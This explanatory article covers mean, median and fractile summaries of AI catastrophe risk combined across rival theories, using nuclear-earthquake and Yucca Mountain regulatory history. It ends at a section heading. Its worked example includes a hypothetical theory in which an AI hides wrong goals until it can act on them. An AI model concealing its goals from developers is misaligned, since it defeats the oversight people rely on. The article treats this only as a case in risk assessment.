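# Mean, median and fractile summaries of AI risk combined across rival theories

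## Combining rival theories of AI risk into one distribution

A mean, median or fractile summary of AI risk is a single number drawn from a range of estimates of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The estimates differ widely because researchers hold rival theories of how such systems will behave. An analyst who cannot tell which theory is true can give each one a weight and combine them into a distribution of risk. Someone who has to act on that distribution, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow a new system, usually needs one figure from it. The choice of figure matters because the mean can easily be fifty times the median. Most of the vocabulary comes from earthquake engineering for nuclear plants, where analysts have combined rival models this way since the 1980s.

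### The rival theories

The theories differ mainly over how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the AI developer Anthropic sets out a research strategy for scenarios ranging from one where safety problems prove easy to one where building safe systems is extremely difficult. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, compares an easy problem to the steam engine and a hard one to the Apollo moon programme in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He expects developers to cope if they can detect and evaluate the faults that matter, but he thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out the Apollo case.

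Good behaviour from existing models has not ended the disagreement. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple says these models are better aligned than he expected, but he still puts the low end of his range for existential risk at 5%. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says in the same article that the field was still working "on easy mode" because the models it had to oversee were not yet really superhuman.

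Published estimates often combine all this into one figure. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about 5% by 2070. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The wider range shows how far the estimate can move but not how much weight belongs at each point, so readers cannot derive a median or a 90th fractile from it.

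Carlsmith's openness about this is unusual. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that work on catastrophic AI risk typically handles disagreement through narrative or by exploring several scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities. The paper came out of a workshop of 22 experts, who leaned towards keeping several models of the same risk. It suggests averaging the models' results, much as weather forecasters do, but leaves open how to combine models whose answers diverge.

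### Logic trees and weights

The earthquake engineers' device for this job is the logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a question on which experts disagree, and each branch leaving the fork is one possible answer. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a widely used earthquake-hazard program, defines a branch as a value paired with a number between 0 and 1. That number is the weight, and the weights at any one fork must add up to one. (The manual allows the weight to be either a degree of confidence or a probability, a disagreement with large consequences for the mean.)

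Later forks depend on earlier ones. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) illustrates this with a small tree in which two models have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first splits three ways according to the value of a parameter. The weight on each of those values assumes that the first model is right, so the analyst multiplies the weights along a complete path to get the path's weight.

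A probability tree for AI might first split on whether training produces broadly benign systems, with 0.55 on yes and 0.45 on no. If it doesn't, the failures are either ordinary faults that developers can fix (two-thirds) or wrong goals (one-third). If the goals are wrong, either developers usually catch them (two-thirds) or the AI hides them until it can act (one-third). Each complete path is a theory, and multiplying along the paths gives the four theories probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. For each theory, the analyst then estimates the risk of catastrophe if that theory is true.

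Trees used in practice are far larger. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 6,885 branches for a single nuclear site. It combines alternative earthquake zone maps, maximum magnitudes and earthquake rates with 17 models of how shaking travels through rock. When a tree is too big to work through every path, OpenQuake draws paths at random, picking those with more weight more often.

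The arithmetic assumes that the branches are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that practical trees meet this condition. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, point out that an analyst who adds branches to avoid leaving something out becomes more likely to count the same model twice under two names. They also distinguish a strong sense of covering every possibility, in which the tree includes all possible values, from a weak sense, in which it includes only those that the scientific literature recognises.

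Only the weak sense is realistic for AI. No one can list every way a new kind of system might behave, and a theory that nobody has thought of gets a weight of zero by default. More than one theory may also be true, since one developer's systems could have harmless faults while another's have hidden goals. A set of weights adding up to 100% can therefore look more complete than the knowledge behind it.

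### Uncertainty between theories and chance within one

The tree includes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and appears as differences between theories. Aleatory variability is the randomness that remains within a theory even if that theory is true. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) brought both terms into earthquake work in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a guide that the US nuclear regulator co-sponsored.

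Budnitz and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Suppose seismologists had thousands of years of earthquake records for a site. Their epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, because they would know which model was right, but they still could not say how hard the ground would shake next year.

If someone could rerun the arrival of advanced AI a thousand times, there would be about one catastrophe if a theory that puts the risk at 0.1% were true, and about 800 if a theory that puts it at 80% were true. The count would soon show which theory was right, but the outcome of the next run would still be uncertain, because it might depend on which company built it first or whether an engineer happened to notice an odd result. In reality there is only one run, so researchers have to judge between the theories on indirect evidence.

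*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and nobody has a full blueprint of the systems because developers train them on data instead of designing each part.

Probability therefore applies twice, within each theory and across the theories. The model of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper on nine attack scenarios, has this structure. It gives each scenario a distribution over its mean annual risk to represent the uncertainty of the experts who supplied the inputs. In almost every scenario, the distribution widens as the assumed AI capability rises. The experts shared an account of each attack and were uncertain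 about the quantities in it, which is a milder uncertainty than a dispute over whether AI systems will conceal their goals.

Budnitz and colleagues call the border between the two kinds of uncertainty somewhat arbitrary, and note that some leading philosophers of probability recognise only the kind that comes from ignorance. One analyst may treat as luck what another treats as a detail that further study would settle. Where analysts draw the border affects some summaries but not the mean.

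### The four-theory example

The example below uses four theories. Its weights and risks are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

| Theory | Weight | Risk within the theory | Weight × risk | Running total of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: training yields benign AI | 55% | 0.1% | 0.055% | 55% |
| B: failures are common but fixable | 30% | 1% | 0.30% | 85% |
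| C: wrong goals are common but usually caught | 10% | 5% | 0.50% | 95% |
| D: AI hides wrong goals until it can act on them | 5% | 80% | 4.00% | 100% |

The mean risk is the sum of each theory's risk multiplied by its weight. The fourth column adds up to 4.855%, or 4.9% after rounding, though no single theory has that risk. Budnitz and colleagues work through a similar case in which damaging earthquakes strike either once in a hundred years (weight 0.4) or once in a thousand (weight 0.6). The mean is about 0.46% a year, which is not the rate in either model. They call such an average the predictive probability and warn that very unlikely high values can greatly affect it.

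The median risk divides the total weight in half. When the theories are ranked by risk, the cumulative weight passes 50% at theory A, so the median is 0.1%. The median would be the same whether theory D's risk was 10% or 100%.

A fractile is the risk below which a stated share of the weight lies, so the median is simply the 50th fractile. To find one, OpenQuake sorts the results from lowest to highest, adds up the weights in that order and interpolates between neighbouring values. Interpolation makes little difference with thousands of closely spaced branches. With four theories it would produce risks that belong to none of them, so it is cleaner to take the first risk at which the running total reaches the stated share. The 84th fractile is then 1%, since A and B together hold 85% of the weight. The 90th is 5% and the 99th is 80%. (The 84th is a popular choice because, on a bell curve, 84%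 of the probability lies below the point one standard deviation above the average.)

To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first turns each risk p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 80% becomes 4 to 1 and 0.1% becomes 1 to 999. The natural logarithms of the four odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and +1.39. Their weighted average is −5.40, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 222, or a probability of 0.45%. On this scale the distance from 0.1% to 1% is about the same as the distance from 1% to 9%, so a theory that gives a very low risk can pull the result down much more than it can pull down the ordinary mean.

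The mean of 4.9% lies above the 84th fractile of 1%, so theories holding 85% of the weight have risks well below the average. This is common in distributions with a long upper tail. In the Finnish calculations, Mäntyniemi and colleagues plot hazard curves, each of which gives the yearly frequency with which each level of ground shaking is exceeded at one site. At a frequency of one in 100,000 years, the mean curve is closer to the median than to the 84th fractile. At one in a million, it is roughly halfway between them. At one in ten million, it is closer to the 84th fractile, and it keeps approaching that curve as the shaking becomes rarer. The mean shifts in this way because, for rarer events, it depends more on the few branches that make such events likely.

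Each of these figures leaves out most of the table. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of methods by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in which a worst case is near the bottom and a single best estimate, such as a mean or median, is level 3. Level 4 combines both kinds of uncertainty in one risk curve, while level 5 uses a family of curves to keep them separate. Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI, so that decision-makers see the full uncertainty. But a decision-maker who has seen all the curves must still say yes or no, which requires some rule for weighing them against each other.

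### Risk and outcome

Discussions of the median often confuse two distributions. The combined distribution is over the probability of catastrophe, and in the example it has four possible values, one for each theory. The other distribution is over outcomes, with a 4.9% probability of catastrophe and a 95.1% probability of no catastrophe. The 4.9% is the mean risk, which accounts for both uncertainty about which theory is right and chance within each theory.

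The median outcome is "no catastrophe" whenever the mean risk is under 50%. This is very weak reassurance, since it holds even when the mean risk is 49%. The median risk across theories gives different information. If there were only one theory, with a risk of 40%, the median risk would be 40%, which most people would find alarming, but the median outcome would still be "no catastrophe". A forecaster who expects things to go well "in the median case" could mean the median outcome or the median risk, so listeners should ask which.

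The combined distribution can turn into the distribution of outcomes, because the border between ignorance and chance is not sharp. Suppose an analyst decides that the 80% in theory D reflects missing knowledge rather than chance. The analyst can then split D into one version in which catastrophe is certain (weight 4%) and another in which it is impossible (weight 1%). The mean is still 4.9%, but the 99th fractile rises from 80% to 100%. If the analyst splits A, B and C in the same way, every risk becomes either 0% or 100%, and the combined distribution is then the distribution of outcomes. The median risk falls from 0.1% to zero without any new evidence about AI. Budnitz and colleagues note in a footnote that the expected value is not sensitive to the distinction between the two types of uncertainty, although an analyst has to include both to get it right.

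### A decision that turns on the summary

Suppose a government can delay the deployment of an advanced AI system. The delay would lose 2% of the total value at stake, for example because medical and economic benefits would arrive late, but extra safety work during the delay would halve the risk of catastrophe under every theory. A catastrophe would destroy all of that value. The government should then accept the delay if it cuts the risk by more than two percentage points. Whether it does depends on which summary of the risk the government uses.

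| Summary | Before the delay | Reduction, in percentage points | Delay worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.05 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | 0.24 | No |
| 84th fractile | 1% | 0.5 | No |
| Mean | 4.9% | 2.4 | Yes |
| 90th fractile | 5% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 99th fractile | 80% | 40 | Yes |

Officials who go by the mean or the 90th fractile will delay, and officials who go by the median or the 84th fractile will not, even if they all agree on every weight, every risk and what would be lost by waiting. The 84th and 90th fractiles are only six points apart, but they lead to opposite decisions because the boundary between theories B and C falls between them. If two points of weight moved from B to C, the 84th fractile would rise from 1% to 5%, and officials who go by it would delay too.

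Taking the theories one at a time shows where the disagreement comes from. Under theory A, the delay loses 2% of what is at stake and saves 0.05%, a net loss of 1.95%. Under B, the net loss is 1.5%. Those two theories hold 85% of the weight, so the government will most probably look back on the delay as a waste. Under C, there is a net gain of 0.5%. Under D, the gain is 38%, which outweighs the losses under A and B even though D has a weight of only 5%.

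## How nuclear regulators came to use the mean

Nuclear regulators have had to choose among these summaries for real sites, and in the United States they changed their minds more than once. The Department of Energy rejected two mean estimates of earthquake hazard in 1992. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved from the median to the mean for earthquake design between 1997 and 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a median for nuclear waste in 2005, then adopted the mean in 2008. Only some of the agencies' reasons for these decisions apply to rival theories of AI.

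### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plant sites in the central and eastern United States, where damaging earthquakes are rare and the historical record is sparse. Livermore did its study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, while EPRI is funded by the utilities. Both groups asked experts for rival models of where earthquakes start and how the shaking travels, then combined the answers into a range of hazard curves for each site.

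The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own nuclear sites, such as Savannah River in South Carolina, and needed a single curve to design for. In March 1991 a DOE working group asked three investigators why the two studies gave such different results. According to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992), a section of the design standard that followed, the studies shared some experts and had broadly similar input. They differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty, especially about which model was right.

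DOE's *Approach Selected* (1992), a later section of the same standard, measures the difference at 69 commercial plant sites. For each site, analysts divided the 85th percentile of the hazard by the median, a ratio that grows as the experts' models diverge. For peak ground acceleration, a common measure of shaking, Livermore's ratios were about 3 to 3.5 times EPRI's. Leaving out the model of one Livermore ground-motion expert, AE5, reduced the difference to about a factor of 2.

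This wide spread pulled the Livermore mean upwards. At the sites in the study, the mean was generally above the 85th percentile, much as the mean in the four-theory example is above the 84th. A 1991 analysis by McCann found that the mean at Savannah River was sensitive to the part of the distribution above about the 90th percentile. The working group doubted that curves so high in the distribution described realistic earthquakes. DOE admitted that this view was controversial, but it considered the doubt serious enough that percentiles above the 85th should not dominate the choice of design shaking.

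The group also rejected the EPRI mean, partly because it might be too low. Robin McGuire had compared EPRI's input with the historical record and concluded that some of its expert teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes happen. The other mean might be too high, so DOE decided not to use either one for design or as the single curve in a risk assessment. It proposed instead to derive a correction for a "pseudo-mean" from the ratios of the 85th percentile to the median. The corrected curve would still rise when experts disagreed more, but the most extreme models would affect it less.

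DOE's complaints were about the inputs, and it did not argue that averaging over rival models was wrong in principle. Livermore later put the questions to experts again, and the preliminary results gave DOE's doubts some support. They cut the mean hazard for Savannah River by a factor of about eight at a peak acceleration of 0.20 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. By comparison, dropping theory D from the four-theory example and giving its weight to theory A would cut the mean from 4.9% to 0.86%, a factor of less than six. The Savannah River result suggests that much of the original mean came from the way the experts had expressed their uncertainty, and the same could easily happen with a survey of AI researchers.

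### Reactor rules at the NRC

The NRC's earthquake guidance later moved from the median to the mean. Under Regulatory Guide 1.165, from 1997, applicants for new reactors derived the design earthquake from the median hazard. Regulatory Guide 1.208, from 2007, gave them a method that uses the mean. A median is less affected by disputes like the one over AE5, but it also fails to reflect the highest curves when they are right.

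The NRC had settled on means much earlier for the risk of a whole plant, as opposed to the shaking at its site, in its safety goals of 1986. The goals define an acceptable risk as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Because deaths are hard to calculate directly, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) applies the goals through two substitutes: how often the reactor core would be damaged, and how often a large amount of radioactivity would escape early.

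An owner who wants to change the terms of a plant's licence must show that the change adds little to the mean frequencies of core damage and large early releases. The NRC will consider an increase in core-damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must also show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

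The mean is only one part of the decision. NRC describes the lines between these regions as deliberately blurry, and its staff examine an application more closely as the result approaches one of them. The size of the risk is one of five principles. The other four require an owner to comply with existing regulations, keep several layers of defence, maintain safety margins and monitor the effects of the change.

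The way regulators handle the choice of model is another reason for caution in treating plant risk as a precedent for AI. The guide distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump, from uncertainty about which model to use. Most software can carry the first kind through the calculation and produce a distribution of results. For the choice of model, the NRC has often accepted a "consensus model", meaning one with a published basis that has passed peer review and been widely adopted. A plant's mean risk may therefore be largely an average over input values within one agreed model. AI researchers have no agreed model of how advanced systems will behave, so the earthquake studies, with their rival experts, are the closer comparison.

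### Choices in other countries

Other countries have made different choices. Mäntyniemi and colleagues reproduce a table from a 2015–2018 survey of how nine countries define the earthquake a nuclear plant must withstand. Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom used the mean hazard. Finland used the median. Germany used the 84th fractile in the north and the median in the south. The table lists no such statistic for France, Spain, the Netherlands or Sweden.

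These countries can't be ranked by caution on that basis alone, because each also chose how rare an earthquake to design for. Belgium and Switzerland took the mean hazard at a frequency of one in 10,000 years, while Finland took the median at one in 100,000. At the three Finnish sites that Mäntyniemi and colleagues analysed, the level of shaking set by the Finnish rule has a mean frequency of about 1.3 to 1.6 in 100,000 years, which is still six to eight times rarer than the Belgian and Swiss target. A regulator can therefore offset a low summary with a strict limit.

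The offset has to change as events get rarer, because the Finnish mean moves further from the median. The table below shows, for each site, the ratio of the mean frequency of a given level of shaking to the median frequency.

| Peak ground acceleration | Loviisa | Olkiluoto | Hanhikivi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 g | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 g | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 g | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.64 |

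Almost any earthquake in the region produces shaking of 0.0001 g, so at that level the choice of model for how shaking travels makes no difference and the curves converge. At 0.1 g the models give different results, which adds to the uncertainty about how often earthquakes occur.

If Finland replaced the median with the mean and kept its target frequency of one in 100,000 years, the design shaking would rise by between 16% and 54%, depending on the site and on how fast the ground vibrates. Finnish rules also ask owners to consider more extreme earthquakes, with an indicative frequency of one in ten million years. For those, the increase would be between 24% and 104%. At Hanhikivi, the mean exceeds the 84th fractile for the slowest vibrations.

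Mäntyniemi and colleagues warn that using the median would leave out a magnitude 7 earthquake in Finland that experts considered plausible but extremely rare. The median was still the Finnish rule when they wrote in 2023, and they note that its long use there makes change difficult. They recommend that analysts report the mean, the median and four other fractiles so that later decision-makers can see the spread.

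Finland's experience with the median is a limited guide for AI, because the Finnish means and medians are usually close together. In most of the Finnish results the mean frequency is less than twice the median, and the largest ratio is about 13, compared with 49 in the four-theory example. A regulator can compensate for a median that is somewhat too low by choosing a rarer earthquake, but there is no obvious equivalent adjustment when the median leaves out nearly all of the risk.

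### A median for Yucca Mountain

The longest public argument over the two summaries concerned nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress selected Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only candidate for a national repository. A 1992 law told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation limits for it that were "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA's first rule, in 2001, allowed a nearby resident a mean dose of up to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. (Natural background radiation gives the average American about 300 millirem a year.)

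But the Academy had found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years, since the highest doses might come several hundred thousand years later. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the cut-off, so EPA had to write a limit for the period after 10,000 years.

DOE, which would build the repository, estimates future doses by running a computer model about 300 times. Each run uses different values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast the waste containers corrode, and produces a dose for a hypothetical resident of the nearby Amargosa Valley. The result is a distribution of doses rather than the distribution of probabilities in the four-theory example, but the problem of picking one number is the same.

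EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) proposed to keep the 15 millirem limit and the mean for the first 10,000 years. From then until one million years, the limit would be 350 millirem, and DOE would compare it with the median. EPA based the 350 millirem figure on the difference in natural background radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado.

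EPA favored the median for two main reasons. First, uncertainty grows over such long periods, and a few very high results can dominate a mean. Second, analysts tend to choose pessimistic assumptions when unsure, and several of these in one run can compound into a physically very unlikely dose. EPA wanted a measure of "central tendency" that extreme results at either end would not disturb. It considered the geometric mean but rejected it because a computer can produce meaningless doses as small as 10⁻²⁰ millirem, whose logarithms would drag the result down. A dose of exactly zero has no logarithm.

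EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008) records that DOE supported the proposal and many other commenters opposed it. DOE imagined two equally likely runs, one with a dose of 1,000 millirem and the other with 0.001, and objected that the high run would have nearly a million times as much influence on the mean. This is not a defect if, as EPA assumes, the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, because the high dose would then also do a million times as much harm.

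DOE's better argument was that the highest doses come from runs in which many inputs lie far out in the tails of their distributions, where analysts know least. A mean that depends on those runs is itself uncertain. The working group made a similar complaint about the Livermore study, and the objection holds even when harm is proportional to dose.

Nevada, which opposed the repository, wanted EPA to remove what it called "statistical gerrymandering". State of Nevada (2005) calculated that the proposed limit, a median of 350 millirem, was equivalent to a mean of about 1,000, because DOE's mean at the time of the highest doses was nearly three times its median. DOE's models put the median peak at around 300 millirem, so the site would narrowly pass the proposed test but clearly fail if the same limit applied to the mean. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, cited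 a median of about 200 and a mean of about 600, with which the site would also pass on the median and fail on the mean.

The State of Nevada illustrated its objection to the median with a hypothetical in which engineers use a model to test a city's levees against five storms. The model predicts 0, 1, 4, 45 and 650 deaths. The median is 4, which might seem tolerable, but the mean is 140. Nevada also pointed out that EPA had considered many of the same objections to the mean in 2001 and chosen it anyway. Nevada argued that if DOE's assumptions were too pessimistic, DOE should correct its model, and EPA should not choose a summary that hides the problem.

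A limit on the mean also lets many runs exceed it, which weakens one of Nevada's arguments. About 42% of DOE's runs exceeded 350 millirem, and Nevada said that no site with a 42% chance of failure could be adequate. If doses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, and the mean is three times the median, then a site whose mean exactly equals the limit would have about 23% of its runs above it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on an upper fractile, and some commenters asked for the 95th or 99th percentile.

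David Kocher, another commenter, showed that the median test would become easier to pass as the applicant's knowledge of the site got worse. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the dose. If the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the 5th, σ is about 2.1 and the mean is about 9 times the median. If it is 10,000 times the 5th, σ is about 2.8 and the mean is about 50 times the median. So a test that allowed a median of 350 millirem could allow a mean of about 3,000 millirem in the first case and more than 17,000 in the second.

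EPA's evidence also fitted its proposal badly. It had pointed out that the mean in DOE's assessments could exceed the 95th percentile at some times after early disruptive events, such as a volcanic intrusion or someone drilling into the repository. In comments published by EPA, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a non-profit group, replied that the distributions behaved normally at the times that mattered for the limits. Over a million years, the peak 95th-percentile dose was more than four times the peak mean. EPA was therefore using a problem with early events to justify dropping the mean for the distant future, while keeping it for the early period.

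### The 2008 rule

The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the limit for the later period to 100 millirem and applied the arithmetic mean throughout. By Nevada's conversion between median and mean, this made the test about ten times stricter than the proposal. The lower limit made it 3.5 times stricter, and the change from median to mean added a further factor of nearly 3, which a comparison of the two published limits would miss.

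EPA returned to the mean mainly for legal reasons. The Academy's report had recommended comparing "the mean values of calculations" with the standard. In 2005 EPA wrote that the Academy had not explicitly addressed the choice of measure, but in 2008 it accepted that the recommendation was clear and that the 1992 law obliged EPA to follow it. DOE had objected that the Academy gave no technical grounds for the recommendation and had not considered how skewed doses in the distant future would be. EPA acknowledged that commenters had raised substantive issues about the median and the geometric mean, but concluded that the technical points "do not require response".

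The rule therefore establishes only that the mean was the safe reading of the law, not that the median misrepresents the danger or that EPA had been wrong to worry about extreme runs. The NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) adopted the same mean and limit, but the law required the NRC to be consistent with EPA, so the two rules are not independent support for the mean.

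EPA also controlled the extremes separately, by letting DOE leave out any event with less than a one in 100 million chance per year, or about 1% over a million years. This threshold was in both the proposal and the final rule. Some commenters wanted to lower or abolish it, since a very unlikely event would have little weight in the mean anyway. EPA replied that it would then have to consider events so rare that the geological record might contain no trace of them. The regulators' mean is therefore an average over only the possibilities they have agreed to include. The threshold applies to events, not theories, but even a similar 1% cut-off on the theories' weights would keep theory D in the calculation, because its weight is 5%.

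The NRC had given a more substantive defence of the mean in its own Yucca Mountain rule of 2001, which the State of Nevada quoted against EPA. The Academy had asked for a limit on individual risk, which depends on both the size of a dose and the probability of receiving it. Since nobody could show which of DOE's simulated futures would occur, the NRC required DOE to average them, weighting each by its probability.

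This reasoning assumes that the weights are probabilities. As Mäntyniemi and colleagues recount, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer denied this for logic trees in a 2005 paper that argued against using the mean, and Robin McGuire and colleagues defended the mean in a reply the same year.

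## The argument for deciding on the mean

The case for the mean assumes that a theory's weight is the probability that the theory is true, which Abrahamson and Bommer rejected. If it is, the mean risk is the probability of catastrophe, and a government that wants to minimise its expected loss from a single event needs only the mean. Engineers who interpret the weights this way also object that fractiles change when analysts revise the list of theories and do not add up across sources of risk.

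### From weights to expected loss

Suppose that exactly one theory on the list is true. Write w for the probability of each theory and p for the risk within it. The law of total probability then gives the chance of catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The right-hand side is the definition of the mean risk, so in the four-theory example the chance of catastrophe is 4.9%.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, illustrate the formula with two boys and five biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Each boy is equally likely to make the next toss, and he picks one of his own coins at random. Tim's coins therefore have a weight of 1/4 each and Tom's 1/6 each, so the probability of heads is 0.54. That is the right probability for anyone betting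 on the toss, even though none of the coins has it.

The three seismologists think the example is a poor model of a logic tree. In an earthquake study, they argue, the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, so 0.54 is not the long-run frequency of anything. That matters a great deal over many tosses but makes no difference to a single bet, because the gambler still cannot tell which coin is in play. A catastrophe that can happen only once is like a single bet.

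The next step is from probability to loss. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and assume for now that it is the same under every theory. An option that costs c then has an expected loss of

c + L × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) = c + L × mean risk

where each p is the risk that remains if the government takes that option. The spread between theories has dropped out. A government that somehow knew the risk to be 4.9% would have the same reason to pay for a given reduction in the mean as one facing the four rival theories.

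But it has to work out the mean separately for each option. The delay in the earlier example halved the risk under every theory. If the extra safety work instead did nothing about an AI that hides its goals, the risk in theory D would stay at 80% and the mean would fall by only 0.43 percentage points. The delay would then no longer be worth its 2% cost, even though the mean risk without the delay would still be 4.9%.

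Engineers use the same arithmetic to estimate how often an earthquake would melt a reactor core. In an example that Mäntyniemi and colleagues reproduce, shaking between 0.45 g and 0.55 g has an annual frequency of about 0.0011, and the core melts in about half of such cases. That range contributes about 0.00055 core melts a year, and the engineers add up the contributions from all ranges. If there are rival curves for the shaking and for the plant's strength, they weight every pairing. When the two sets of weights are independent, the weighted average frequency of core melt is the same as the frequency calculated from the two mean curves. But an engineer who starts from the median hazard curve cannot generally recover either the mean or the median frequency of core melt.

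### Redrawing the theories

In 1997, a US National Research Council panel reviewed the earthquake guide by Budnitz and colleagues and gave a different reason to distrust fractiles. Its chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. An analyst can treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a zone, or can model individual faults whose number, position and length are uncertain. Little is known about the faults, so both models give about the same mean hazard. But the fault model treats as ignorance what the first model treats as chance, and this moves every fractile curve, including the median.

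Analysts can merge theories of AI as well as split them. Theories C and D both involve wrong goals but differ over whether developers usually catch those goals. One analyst might think that whether developers catch them depends on a fixed but undiscovered fact about training methods, and keep the theories separate. Another might think it depends on accidents in a particular training run, and merge them into one theory with a weight of 15%. The risk within the merged theory is (0.5% + 4.0%) ÷ 0.15, or 30%. The table gives the result of this merger and two others.

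| Summary | Four theories | C and D merged | A and B merged | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.42% | 4.9% |
| 84th fractile | 1% | 1% | 0.42% | 4.9% |
| 90th fractile | 5% | 30% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 99th fractile | 80% | 30% | 80% | 4.9% |

Merging C and D raises the 90th fractile sixfold and cuts the 99th by more than half. Merging A and B quadruples the median. If the analyst merges everything, only one risk is left, so every fractile equals the mean. Officials who go by the median would then accept the delay they had refused, because halving a 4.9% risk lowers it by more than two percentage points.

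The panel supported its view with the example of a coin toss. The uncertainty about the result is all chance before the toss and all ignorance once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but a rational gambler should accept the same odds at both moments. The panel noted that engineers often preferred the median, and it found no clear rationale for this in the guide it was reviewing.

Marzocchi and his co-authors argue that the border between chance and ignorance need not be arbitrary. They set it by choosing observations that could test the model, such as whether shaking at one site exceeds a given level in each of many similar periods. Chance is then the long-run frequency in that set of observations, and ignorance is not knowing the frequency. This works for a site with regular small earthquakes, but it is much harder to apply to the arrival of advanced AI, which has no series of similar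 periods to count. The panel's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for earthquakes.

The argument also has limits that its supporters sometimes miss. The National Academies panel rejected the conclusion that only the mean is admissible, because a decision may also have to allow for future changes in the estimate. And the mean stays fixed only when analysts relabel uncertainty they have already counted. It rises if they add new uncertainty at the high end, as it did in the Livermore study. In their comparison of thirty hazard studies of individual sites, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas even use the ratio of the mean to the median as one measure of epistemic uncertainty.

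### Adding risks together

Suppose there are two independent sources of AI risk, such as two companies' systems. Each carries a risk of 10% with weight 0.4 and no risk with weight 0.6. The median risk for each source is zero, so a regulator who judges each one separately by its median will see no danger in either.

For the two together, there are three possible totals:

| Total risk | Weight |
|---|---|
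| 0% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 10% | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The running total of weight passes 50% at the second row, so the median of the sum is 10%, although the two sources' medians add up to zero. Adding upper fractiles can instead give too high a figure. The 80th fractile is 10% for each source, which adds up to 20%, but the 80th fractile of the sum is 10%. The means are 4% each and add up to 8%, which is the mean of the sum.

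(Strictly, 8% is the expected number of catastrophes. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, at 7.84%, because both sources might cause one.)

The means would still add up to 8% if the sources were not independent. For instance, if both companies used the same training method, either both systems might be dangerous or neither. The total would then be 20% with weight 0.4 and zero with weight 0.6, so its median would fall back to zero. A regulator can't find the median of a total without knowing how the sources are related, and nobody knows this with any confidence for AI systems from different developers.

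A median rule also gives applicants a reason to divide up their risks. Suppose ten independent systems each have a risk of 1% at weight 0.4 and no risk otherwise. A regulator who considers them one at a time would find a median of zero each time and approve them all. But the median of the combined risk is 4%, because the median number of dangerous systems is four. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, Robin McGuire made a related argument about nuclear plants in 1993, that the mean lets a regulator meet a safety goal across all sites taken together.

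### The replies of 2005

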